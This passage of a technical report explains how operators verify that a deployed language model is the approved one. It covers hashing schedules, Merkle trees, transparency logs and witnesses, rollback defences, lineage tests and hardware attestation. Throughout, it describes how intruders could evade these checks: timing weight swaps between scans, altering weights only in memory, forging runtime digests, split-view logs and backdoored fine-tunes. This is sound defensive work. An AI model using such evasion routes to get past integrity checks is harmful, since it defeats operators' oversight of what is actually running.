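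The library stops if the digest is wrong, but if the environment has changed, it only warns and then loads the model anyway, unless the operator changes the default setting. Dhekne also says that the protection does not cover a compromised host. The library hashes the file in pieces and then reads it again to load it, so a change between the two readings could go unnoticed.

For a 7-billion-parameter language model, the environment check would detect few relevant changes because the package list leaves out PyTorch and Transformers, which commonly run such models, and the library does not record GPU drivers. The operator could add those versions to the deployment manifest and compare them at each start. This would detect a switch to a faster serving library that changes some answers even though the model files stay the same.

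### What hashing costs

*AI Supply Chain Security* estimates hashing times for models of several sizes. Campbell assumes that an ordinary processor hashes 500 MB per second in software, and that a processor with special instructions for the SHA-3 hash function hashes 5 GB per second. At these speeds, the 14 GB example takes 28 seconds on the ordinary processor and 2.8 seconds on the faster one, while a 350 GB model takes 700 and 70 seconds. Campbell took the speeds from typical published benchmarks and calls them "order-of-magnitude assumptions". These times don't include reading the file from disk.

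Dhekne measured a somewhat lower speed with SHA-256. Verification took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, or 307 to 312 MiB per second. (A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes.) If that rate held for larger files, the example model would take about 43 seconds and a 350 GB model about 18 minutes. Each figure is the median of three runs on one machine. The file was already in the machine's memory cache, so these measurements also leave out most of the time a slow disk would add.

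Spoczynski and Melara calculate that ordinary processors would need 50 to 100 hours to verify 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another, which implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At Campbell's 500 MB per second, the same work would take 278 hours. Because these estimates differ so much, an operator should time the check on its own servers before choosing a schedule.

Hashing can be made much faster without special hardware. SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so computing a single digest of a large file uses only one processor core. If the program divides the file into chunks and hashes them separately, eight cores can share the work and finish the example model in 3.5 seconds at Campbell's software speed, provided the disk can deliver 4 GB per second.

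### How long a change goes unnoticed

After the model loads, the operator repeats the file check on a schedule. If checks start every T hours and somebody changes a file at a random time, the next check starts T/2 hours later on average and T hours later at worst. With hourly checks, the average wait is half an hour. Hashing adds about 14 seconds for the example model, because on average half of the 28-second pass remains after the program reads the altered part. Without these checks, the average wait would be 45 days, until the next validation.

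More frequent checks shorten the delay and cost more computing time. The table uses Campbell's software speed and assumes one processor core.

| Interval between checks | Average delay | Hashing per day, 14 GB | Hashing per day, 350 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 28 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 18 hours 40 minutes |
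| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes | Impossible: one check takes almost 12 minutes |

Hourly checks look reasonable for the example model, but it makes sense to check the small files more often, because hashing a system prompt, configuration or tokenizer takes milliseconds. Checking them every minute cuts the average detection delay to 30 seconds.

These averages assume that the altered file stays in place. An intruder could instead swap the weights, restart the server so that it loads them, and put the approved file back. If this takes five minutes, an hourly check has about a 1 in 12 chance of catching the altered file. If the check misses it, every later file check will pass while the server keeps running the intruder's model. A check that reads the file once at loading would catch the swap, so scheduled checks cannot replace it.

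An intruder who knows that checks start on the hour can time a swap to avoid them. The operator can prevent this by running each check at a random minute within its hour. The average delay in detecting a lasting change then rises from 30 to 35 minutes, because two checks may fall almost two hours apart.

The checking program should also run on a different machine from the model and read the storage directly. An intruder with full control of the model's server can replace a checking program there with one that always reports a match, or give the original program a clean copy of the file to check.

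### Checking only a sample

An operator with very large models, or thousands of small ones, may want to hash only part of the data in each check. The example model divides into about 13,350 chunks of 1 MiB. A random 1% sample contains about 134 chunks, which one core can hash in 0.3 seconds.

Checking a sample is more likely to detect a change that affects many chunks. If the program checks n of a model's N chunks and m chunks have been altered, the probability of missing the change is approximately (1 − n/N)^m. With a 1% sample, the program misses the change 99% of the time if one chunk was altered, about half the time if 69 were, and about 1% of the time if 459 were. If every chunk has changed, as after a complete replacement of the model or an extra round of fine-tuning, the first chunk checked reveals it.

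Sampling may not reliably catch a targeted edit. At 16 bits per parameter, the 32.8 million parameters that Fogel and colleagues altered would fill about 63 chunks if they were stored together. A 1% sample would miss them slightly more than half the time. Their verifier reads everything, so it is certain to find them.

If the operator checks a new random 1% of the chunks every hour, a lasting change to one chunk goes undetected for about 100 hours on average. If the program instead works through all the chunks in a shuffled order without repeats, the average falls to about 50 hours. A full check every 100 hours would need the same amount of hashing and give the same 50-hour average, so sampling doesn't reduce the hashing needed to find small changes. It does find large changes within the hour.

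The example model makes this worse because a new file arrives every night. The program covers at most 24% of the chunks in 24 hourly samples before it has to start again. Since a full hourly check takes only 11 minutes of computing per day, the operator has little reason to sample. Operators who do sample should keep the selection secret and always hash the small files in full.

### Merkle trees

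A single digest of a 14 GB file shows that something changed but not where. A Merkle tree, a structure of hashes built on top of one another, also shows the location. The program hashes each chunk, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and continues until one digest remains. With c for a chunk:

- the digest of a chunk is H(0 ‖ c);
- the digest of a pair is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

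The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of digests as a chunk of the file. The final digest, called the root, depends on every bit of the model, and the operator needs to sign only its 32 bytes. The root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the manifest must record the method and the chunk size.

For 13,350 chunks, the tree has 14 levels above the chunks, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is the first power of two that is at least 13,350. To find an altered chunk, the program compares the current file's tree with a stored copy of the approved tree. It starts at the root, where the digests differ, and at each level below follows the digest that differs from the approved one, reaching the chunk after 14 steps. If several chunks have changed, it follows each branch that differs.

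Building the current tree requires hashing the whole file, so the tree does not save work in a full check. A plain signed list of all chunk digests would also locate a change, and for the example model it would be only about 430 KB. The tree is more useful for partial checks, because a program can verify one chunk against the signed root with just that chunk and 14 other digests totalling 448 bytes.

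Spoczynski and Melara propose separate trees for the layers or shards of a model, so that a failed check can be traced to a particular layer. The location of the changes can help staff judge an alarm, though it does not prove the cause. A single altered chunk may be a disk fault, changes confined to one layer suggest an edit, and changes throughout the model suggest a different model or an unrecorded update.

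They also propose that, after an update, the program hash only the parts that changed and reuse earlier results for the rest. This would avoid most of the hashing for a new adapter on an unchanged base model. It would save little for the example model, because the nightly fine-tuning can alter almost every chunk. The shortcut is also risky if the program relies on the update job to identify the unchanged parts, because it will not check those parts and an intruder can alter them without causing a mismatch.

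### Hashing on the GPU

Large models run on GPUs (graphics processors), which perform thousands of calculations at once, but ordinary processors usually do the hashing. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose doing the hashing on the GPU too. If a model is larger than the GPU's memory, their algorithm loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory before loading the next. It then builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and compares the tree's root with the expected value.

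The paper relies mostly on argument. It claims that the time to verify a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds. In its discussion of empirical scaling, it also states that verification time grows in proportion to model size and that adding GPUs speeds up verification almost in proportion to their number. It gives no running times, test machines or comparison with an ordinary processor for these two scaling statements.

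The claimed delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte conflicts with the paper's own figures. The paper gives 32 GB per second as the speed of the connection between main memory and the GPU, so moving one gigabyte takes 31 milliseconds. The claim could hold only for weights already in GPU memory, and only if hashing ran at more than 1 TB per second. That is about a third of the memory read speed the paper gives for the fastest GPUs.

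Checking and running the model on the same device is meant to remove the gap between the two steps, but the printed code first reads the file into main memory and later loads the model from disk again. Spoczynski and Melara list GPU hashing as available now, but leave hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification to Intel's TDX Connect, which is meant to extend a processor's protected area to attached GPUs. Until operators have such hardware, moving the hashing to a GPU at best makes it faster.

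*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a related system, builds Merkle trees and another type of hash on GPUs. Its benchmarks show speedups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets. These are best cases, and they cover only the time-critical phases of authentication, not the whole process of loading a model. If hashing the example model took 0.1 seconds instead of 28, a disk that delivers 2 GB per second would still need 7 seconds to supply the file. Faster hashing therefore helps operators most when the data is already in memory.

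### Changes made only in memory

A server answers requests from a copy of the weights in memory, which file checks do not cover. Spoczynski and Melara describe how an attacker could alter this copy through a memory error in the serving software, a malicious device that writes directly to GPU memory, or misuse of the mechanism that updates the model. The file on disk stays the same, so even checking it every minute would not reveal the change. In some systems, such as those using In-Cell Learning, the served weights change by design while the released file does not.

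Restarting from a verified file removes any change that exists only in memory. The example model restarts every night to load its update, so such a change lasts 12 hours on average if it occurs at a random time of day. It lasts longer if the nightly job starts training from the served weights, because the change then carries over into the next file.

The operator can also hash the weights in memory, but the result will often differ from the file's digest even when nothing is wrong, because serving programs may reduce the precision of the weights, merge some of them or divide them among several GPUs. The operator therefore needs a second set of reference digests, taken immediately after a verified load. These are valid only for the same software version and the same arrangement of GPUs.

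An example command in Spoczynski and Melara's paper repeats a runtime check every 30 seconds. Hashing the example model would take 28 of those seconds at Campbell's software speed and about 3 at 5 GB per second. Runtime checking is the strongest case for GPU hashing, because the weights are already on the GPU and no disk slows the check. But the program that reads the memory runs on the server being checked, and an intruder who controls that server can supply the expected digests without hashing anything. To trust the result, the operator needs evidence the server's software cannot forge, which hardware attestation aims to provide.

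## Detecting altered or missing provenance records

File and memory checks compare a model with its manifest, so they all pass if somebody deletes a dataset from the provenance record and leaves the weights alone. The record therefore needs its own checks, and a signature check detects only some of the problems it can have.

| What happened to the record | Does its signature verify? | What exposes the fault |
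|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited it | No | The signature check |
| Somebody edited it and signed it again | Yes | A transparency log that someone watches |
| Somebody deleted it | There is nothing to verify | A rule against loading models without records |
| Somebody put back an older version | Yes | Version numbers and expiry dates |
| Somebody attached it to the wrong model | Yes | Comparing the digest in the record with the model's digest |
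| It was false from the start | Yes | Independent evidence, such as the weights themselves |

A program can easily detect that a record belongs to a different model if the record contains the model's digest, as an in-toto statement does. If the record identifies its model only by name and version, the program has no digest to compare. Records from outside sources need the most suspicion. Cisco warns that people can fake the documentation on public model repositories and remove or change metadata, and that often nobody verifies publishers' claims.

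### How a transparency log works

Suppose an intruder gains control of the nightly job's signing identity, removes a dataset from the record and signs the result. To notice the edit, the operator needs evidence of the earlier record that the intruder cannot rewrite. A transparency log can hold that evidence. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites.

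An entry goes into the log as follows, in the version that Valsorda describes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to building a small log:

1. The signer submits an entry, such as the digest of a provenance record with its signature.
2. The log operator adds the entry to the end of the list and computes a Merkle root over all entries.
3. The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Log engineers call this signed log state a checkpoint, a term unrelated to the saved weights of a model.
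4. The signer receives the entry's position, the signed log state and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests needed to get from the entry to the root.

A small log shows how the proof works. Let e₁ to e₄ be the entries for the first four days. Using the same hashing rules as for the chunks of a model:

- h₁ = H(0 ‖ e₁), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄;
- h₁₂ = H(1 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄);
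- R₄ = H(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), which is the root.

The inclusion proof for day 3 consists of h₄ and h₁₂. A verifier hashes its own copy of the day 3 entry to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get a root. If this root equals the signed R₄, the log contains the unaltered entry.

A consistency proof shows that the log operator has only added entries between two log states. After days 5 and 6, the log has a new digest h₅₆ = H(1 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆) and root R₆ = H(1 ‖ R₄ ‖ h₅₆). A verifier who kept R₄ needs only h₅₆ to recompute R₆ and compare it with the signed root. If the operator had altered the day 2 entry in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R₄, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false h₅₆ that hides the change. Proofs between other log sizes can need more digests. For example, going from three entries to four takes h₃, h₄ and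 h₁₂, from which the verifier rebuilds both roots.

An inclusion proof grows by one digest each time the log doubles. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 digests take 640 bytes. For a log that gains one entry a day, a proof needs at most nine digests after a year.

*Rekor v2 GA*, which announces the second version of Sigstore's public log, advises signers to keep the proof with the record and says that the new version doesn't store attestations. If somebody deletes a provenance record, the log can prove that it existed but cannot restore it. Valsorda's server stores the original data before logging its digest, because a lost original looks the same as one that the operator refuses to disclose.

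### Watching for unexpected signatures

The log accepts the intruder's edited record like any other, so it now holds two entries about the same model, both with valid inclusion proofs. To detect the change, someone has to notice the second entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that, for software packages, a log also records what a compromised identity signs, so the identity's owner must look for entries they didn't make.

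Sigstore's rekor-monitor program automatically checks that successive states of the transparency log are consistent and reports entries under chosen identities or key fingerprints, according to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*. After a suspected break-in, the dates of those entries help show when someone else controlled the account.

In the example, the nightly job should sign one set of weights and one record each night. The monitor can compare every entry under the job's identity with the scheduler's list of runs. It should raise an alert for an entry at 3 p.m., a second record for an old model, or a night without any entry. An intruder could stop the real job and sign in its place without changing the number of entries, so the monitor should also compare digests. The scheduler's list must be stored where the job's account cannot edit it.

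If the servers accept signatures without an inclusion proof, an intruder can sign a record without logging it, and the monitor won't find it. The monitor also detects forged records only after they are logged, so with hourly scans a forged record can be in use for up to an hour. For a model that changes once a night, the operator could have the servers wait until the monitor has approved the new entry, which delays each update by at most an hour.

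A monitor can fail silently. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that a new public log starts each year at a new address and that Sigstore freezes the old one. A monitor still reading last year's log would report no unexpected signatures, even if an intruder had made many. Sigstore therefore tells developers never to write the log's address into their programs.

### Witnesses against a dishonest log

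A log operator, or an intruder with the log's signing key, could give the model's servers a version of the log that contains the forged record and give the monitor a version without it. Engineers call this a split view. Both sides receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so nobody can detect the fraud without comparing the two versions.

Witnesses routinely compare states of a transparency log. According to Transparency.dev, a community site for people who build such logs, a witness is an independent party that signs a log state only after verifying that it is consistent with the states it signed before. An honest witness that has signed one version of the log will therefore refuse to sign a conflicting one. Servers and monitors reject any log state without enough witness signatures.

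The number of signatures needed depends on how much the groups of signing witnesses overlap. If there are n witnesses and everyone requires signatures from k of them, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members. With two out of three, the groups may share only one witness, and if that witness is dishonest, it can allow a split view. With three out of four, they share at least two, so one dishonest witness cannot allow a split view alone. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, another log project, describes the worst case, in which the server and the monitor trust entirely different witnesses. The log can then show each group of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing.

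Witnessing is still new. When Sigstore released the second version of its log, it listed witnessing as upcoming work, and NVIDIA's later documentation describes witnessing as part of the design. In April 2026, Transparency.dev was still preparing its own production witness.

Outside witnesses matter more for a private log, because the operator's own administrators could otherwise rewrite the log and sign it again. The entries can stay private, since a witness needs only the signed log states and consistency proofs. But without seeing the entries, the witness cannot judge them. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks on the log operator from the check that entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do only some of these checks and believe they have done them all.

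### Rollback and freeze

In a rollback attack, an intruder restores old weights along with their manifest and provenance record, for example by replacing the day 60 versions with those from day 12. The old signatures still verify, and the log contains genuine entries for all three. This helps the attacker if the old version had a weakness that a later update removed.

In a freeze attack, the intruder only blocks new statements, so the servers keep running the day 60 model and treat it as the latest. Logs are vulnerable to the same attack. Valsorda's first monitoring code had no freshness check, so a log's operator could hide recent entries by sending the monitor an old state. He fixed this with about 15 lines of code that check the time of the witnesses' signatures. His log publishes a new signed state at least once a day, even if nothing has changed, so an old one is easy to recognise.

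The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, addresses both attacks. Sigstore already uses it to distribute the public keys of its logs. TUF gives each signed statement a version number and an expiry date, and divides the signing among roles with separate keys. The example operator could assign them like this:

| Role | What it signs | Who holds the key | Valid for |
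|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for the other top-level roles | Several managers, offline | 1 year |
| Targets | The baseline, and permission for the nightly job to sign new weights | Two assessors | 90 days |
| Nightly, a role to which the assessors delegate | The digests of the latest weights and their provenance record | The training job | 2 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets and nightly statements | The release server | 2 days |
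| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot | A separate server that signs every hour | 6 hours |

A server looking for an update first checks for a new root statement, then fetches the timestamp, snapshot, targets and nightly statements in that order. At each step, it verifies the signatures and rejects any statement that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted. On day 60, the server has accepted version 60 of the nightly statement, so it refuses version 12 if an intruder sends it. If the intruder blocks new statements instead, the timestamp expires within six hours and the server raises an alarm. The snapshot prevents an intruder from combining statements from different days. The nightly statement also lists the provenance record, so the same checks detect a missing or outdated record.

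Separate keys limit what a thief can do. Someone who steals the timestamp key can prolong a freeze attack until the snapshot expires, but cannot approve a model. However, an intruder who controls the training job can sign bad weights under the next version number, and TUF will accept them.

The version check also relies on the server's record of previously accepted versions. A newly installed server has no such record, so only the expiry dates protect it, and those depend on a correct clock. The operator can record a recent version number on each new server when installing it. To return to older weights after a faulty update, the operator must sign them under a new, higher version number.

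### Comparing bills of materials

A server can use TUF to check which record is current, but not whether its contents have changed in a suspicious way. Operators can look for suspicious changes by comparing bills of materials, which list a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats, and recent versions of both can describe models and datasets as well as software. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of model lineage by Cisco and the company VAIL, suggests recording a model's base checkpoints, merges, major datasets and licences, as well as the models that generated its training data and everyone with authority to update it after deployment.

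To compare the bills of day 0 and day 60, a program first verifies both signatures. It then removes details that change with every new file, such as the creation time, document number and order of entries. Next, it matches components by a stable identifier and sorts them into added, removed and changed. Finally, it looks for a signed approval for each difference. Both bills should be in the same format, because converting between CycloneDX and SPDX can lose fields and produce false differences.

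Most differences in a model that learns every night are routine. An operator could sort them like this:

| Difference | Response |
|---|---|
| Same component and version, different digest | Alert at once, because a published version should not change |
| Same weights, different training data or base model | Alert at once |
| A field that was filled in is now empty | Alert |
| A new data source that is not on the approved list | Alert, and hold the update |
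| A new person or company with authority to update the model | Alert |
| A changed licence | Send to the legal team |
| A new library version with a signed approval | Log it |

The second row deserves the most attention because it detects changes to past records. If the weights have the same digest on both dates, they came from the same data and base model, so any difference in those fields means that one of the bills is wrong. An honest correction should come with a signed explanation.

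The comparison finds only differences between two statements. A data source that nobody recorded is missing from both bills, so the program reports nothing.

### Testing lineage from the weights

A record that was false when its author signed it passes all of these checks. If a supplier copies another company's model and claims to have trained it from scratch, the evidence has to come from the weights. Fine-tuning leaves much of a model's numerical structure in place, so a fine-tuned copy usually resembles the original far more than it resembles an independently trained model.

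Cisco released an open-source tool based on this idea in April 2026. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* first compares the two models' configuration files. If they don't settle the matter, it computes five measures from the weights:

- how the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) relate to one another;
- how the sizes of the embeddings are distributed;
- the values in the normalisation layers, small layers that change little in fine-tuning;
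- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- how closely corresponding layers match.

The tool combines these into an identity score, which normally runs from 0 to 1. It leaves the tokenizer out of the decision because unrelated models often share one. It can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, including hard cases such as heavily compressed models and independent copies of a popular design. Help Net Security reports that, at a threshold of 0.70, the tool achieved 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) and 94.6% recall (the share of related pairs found). These figures imply three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture or vocabulary, an explanation that fits a missed relationship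 better than a false match. At a rate of one false match per 56 unrelated pairs, a scan of the full database would produce two or three, although the rate should be lower for ordinary pairs than for deliberately hard ones.

These results are probably optimistic. According to the tool's documentation, Cisco weighted the five measures using a benchmark of 111 pairs, apparently the same pairs used to produce these results.

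The shortcut in the first stage is a bigger problem for detecting tampering. If the configuration files match closely enough, the tool reports a "Confirmed Match" whatever the weights contain. An intruder could install an independently trained model of the same design, keep the configuration file and pass the check. Cisco points out that a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights. An operator should therefore use the identity score, which is based only on the weights, and ignore the verdict.

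Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, combine the weights with the model's behaviour. Let θ_P be the weights of the claimed parent, θ_C those of the suspected child and θ₀ those from which the parent's own training started. The researchers construct a third model with the weights

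θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The constructed model is meant to represent what the child lost or changed in fine-tuning. If the child descends from the parent, its knowledge and the constructed model's should add up to the parent's. To test this, the researchers give all three models the same 300 prompts, collect five answers to each and convert the answers into vectors. A small trained network merges the child's vector with the constructed model's, and a score measures how closely the result matches the parent's vector.

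On models descended from Llama 3.1 8B, the method recognised 97% of true relationships and wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it recognised 99% and wrongly matched 1%. An earlier method, Neural Phylogeny, recognised about 80% of true relationships in both families, but wrongly matched 33% of unrelated pairs in the first and 21% in the second. On 20 more models from four other families, the new method recognised 98% to 99% of true relationships and wrongly matched 1% to 3% of unrelated pairs. The case for the method rests on these tests. The researchers also offer a theorem, but it describes the match as a necessary condition for descent, and their argument that unrelated models cannot meet this condition assumes much of what they set out to prove.

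Someone can try to hide a model's origin through distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers without copying its weights. In a test on image classifiers, detection fell from 99% to 76% for the best imitation and to 36% for the worst. Shang and colleagues call the 76% "almost perfect detection", though it misses about one in four. But even the best imitation reached only 65% accuracy, against 90% for the original. Removing many of a language model's weights also weakens detection, but damages the model. An attacker who knows the test prompts can train the model to answer them as an unrelated model would, so the examiner should keep the prompts secret or write new ones.

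The score also falls with each generation. In one family of image classifiers, it peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models stayed below about 0.20. These tests stopped at four generations, but the example model goes through 89 small updates in a cycle. Its operator has all the weights, so they can compare each night's model with the previous one as well as with day 0.

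Neither method reliably detects one model's influence on another through training data. Chang and colleagues used Cisco's identity score to find the 15 nearest neighbours of each of 37 NVIDIA Nemotron models in a catalogue of 184 models. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 12.0% of the catalogue. Qwen models were 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, and none of the neighbours of those built on Llama weights. For models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights, the share was 11.9%, close to the 12.0% expected by chance, even though NVIDIA documents using Qwen models to generate training data. A provenance record that omitted such data would therefore pass a test of the weights.

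Cisco's "Model Provenance Constitution" excludes this kind of influence because it defines provenance only as derivation of the weights. It also tells reviewers to label doubtful pairs as independent, since a false accusation of copying has immediate legal consequences. An operator looking for tampering should instead investigate doubtful results, because a needless investigation takes a few hours, while a missed substitution can remain in place until the next validation.

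Lineage tests also cannot show whether anyone authorised a derivation. A poisoned copy of the approved model is still descended from it, and both methods are designed to recognise a model after fine-tuning. The backdoor that Fogel and colleagues installed changed so few weights that the altered model would almost certainly count as a match. A failed test can reveal that someone has substituted a different model under the approved name. If the model passes, the operator still has to find a signed approval for the change.

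## Proving which model is running with hardware attestation

An approved model file with a correct provenance record can sit unused while another model answers requests. An intruder may start the server from a different folder, or change a routing rule so that one request in ten goes to another machine. Someone trying to save money may load a copy with lower-precision weights. Checks on the approved files and their records pass in all three cases because those files and records are unchanged. The change affects only the served model, meaning the weights and settings loaded in memory to answer requests.

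An intruder who controls the server can fake a hash of the weights in memory. With hardware attestation, the processor signs the evidence of which model is running, using a key that the server's software cannot read.

### Roles and steps

Hardware attestation of AI models relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts part of its memory and blocks all other software, including the host's operating system, from accessing it. Language models protected this way usually run in a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer inside the encrypted memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

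*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses the Internet Engineering Task Force's names for the parties. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. The verifier checks the machine's evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the digests that an approved machine should report. It can compute these itself for public software, but has to get them from the supplier for secret software. In the example, the model's server is the attester, the security team runs the verifier, and the gateway that forwards users' requests is the relying party.

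A check has five steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its first program and stores the digest in a register. Each program then hashes the next one before running it.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report containing the register values and a free 64-byte field, in which the software places the nonce or a digest that covers it.
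4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms the nonce and compares the register values with the reference values.
5. If everything matches, the relying party releases something the server needs, such as the key that decrypts the weights or the users' requests.

The nonce prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the machine produced before the change. The last step stops an altered server from answering, unless it has another source of keys or requests.

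An intruder could still forward the nonce to a genuine server and present that server's report as its own. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, prevent this by tying the report to the connection. In their system, one company owns a secret adapter, a client sends confidential requests, and both use a cloud server that neither controls. The server computes

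d = SHA-512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

where p is the protocol, n the nonce, K the server's public key on this connection, s the session, ρ the role of the party asking (client or adapter owner), w the name of the service and L the log of the start-up. The value d fills the 64-byte field. Each party recomputes d with the key it sees on its own connection, so a report from another server does not match.

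Li and colleagues tested three normal starts and two with a modified program or modified start-up settings. Both parties rejected the modified machines before releasing any secret, even though the modified program still reported its old name. Two modified starts is a small sample, but chance has little effect on a digest comparison. The test mainly shows that the whole chain works on real hardware.

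### How the weights enter the measurement

The processor measures what a machine loads at the start, and the weights normally arrive later. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the documentation of a commercial service, lists what the evidence covers on Intel machines with NVIDIA GPUs:

| Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD register | The virtual firmware that starts the machine |
| RTMR0 register | The firmware and its configuration |
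| RTMR1 and RTMR2 registers | The kernel, start-up settings and operating system |
| RTMR3 register | The workload, such as the serving software and its configuration |
| GPU report | The GPU model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is off |

The model's weights are in GPU memory while it runs, but the GPU's attestation report contains no digest of them. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report lets a verifier confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of machines with such GPUs, therefore combines the GPU's evidence with the CPU's in one report. The digest of the weights has to come from the CPU's evidence.

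The company Tinfoil (2026) commits each machine to its weights before they load. Its software builds a Merkle tree over the model's files in 4 KB blocks and puts the root in the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. Whenever the serving program reads a block from disk, the Linux component dm-verity checks it against the root and returns an error if it does not match. Because this check happens during the read, there is no gap between checking and loading in which the block could be changed. Tinfoil protects the machine's configuration file similarly, by putting its digest in the same settings.

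Alternatively, the serving program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the digest to a register or to the 64-byte field. Imamura describes this arrangement for secret weights behind an open-source server. The verifier can inspect the code that computes the digest, so it can trust the result. Duddu and He (2026) built such a system on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. Hashing the weights once at the start took 58 to 65 seconds for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model took 59 seconds, about twice as long as the example model would need at the 500 MB per second that *AI Supply Chain Security* assumes.

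As with file checks, the program must build the model from the same bytes it hashed. When Li and colleagues replaced a file after the check, a loader that reopened the files could read the replacement. A read-only disk image prevents this.

Anything the server fetches later stays outside the measurement unless the measured program hashes it too. This can include the system prompt, adapters and retrieved documents. Settings matter as much as files. An adapter changes the output of a layer to

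f(h) = W₀h + λB(Ah)

where h is the layer's input, W₀ the original weights, A and B the adapter's weights, and λ a scale. If somebody sets λ to zero, the adapter's digest still matches, but the model answers as if the adapter were absent.

An outside customer also learns little about a secret model from a matching digest. Imamura proposes testing the model inside another confidential machine, which signs the results together with the digest of the weights. The supplier could run many tests and show only the good results, so customers should specify the test in advance. His prototype scans a Python script for security flaws, which is much easier than evaluating a language model.

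Most of these systems measure the weights only once. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models on users' own devices, repeats the check while the model runs. A timer in the protected area regularly triggers a check of a few layers for a hidden watermark in their activations (the intermediate values they compute). If the watermark is missing, the device is reset. Checking only some layers reduces the overhead, but a change elsewhere can go undetected until the affected layer is selected.

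### Deployments and costs

Several companies already sell confidential AI services. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, Tinfoil, Venice and others as in production, along with a preview from Microsoft's Azure and a design paper by Anthropic.

Cohere gives its customers a program that checks the evidence for every session and refuses to connect if the check fails. The program sends its own nonce on AMD machines, while on Intel machines it accepts a token, which expires within minutes, from Intel's verification service. For AMD machines, Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases and records them in Sigstore's public log, so it cannot quietly give one customer a different set. Cohere's web application displays a green shield for each confidential model, but the company warns customers not to treat it as proof.

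Published performance overheads range from almost nothing to about 80%, partly because studies measure different things. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, comparing the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so a comparison by researchers outside the industry would be welcome.

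| Source | What it measured | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One GPU, standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | A 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | An 8-billion-parameter model | Under 7% |
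| Li and colleagues | Their service compared with plain use of the model, both in a confidential machine | 0.9% |
| Duddu and He | Producing the signed evidence | 0.02% to 0.18% |
| Tinfoil | Loading weights from disk with every block checked | About 80% more loading time |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command from the processor is encrypted in transit and takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When the program bundled all the commands into one, each step took 1.04 times as long. An operator who sees a 35% slowdown should look at the serving software before giving up on confidential computing.

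The small percentages from Li and colleagues and from Duddu and He leave out the overhead of running in a confidential machine. Duddu and He's percentages are also low because their runs are slow. A second model checks every answer for leaks, which alone takes 8.6 seconds. Asad and Grunseid measured neither attestation nor start-up time, so adding up the rows does not give the total overhead for a complete service.

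With suitable software, the overhead of answering requests should be a few percent at most for the example model on one GPU. Sending the 14 GB of weights to the GPU would take 1.4 seconds at the 10 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted transfers.

### When the approved model changes

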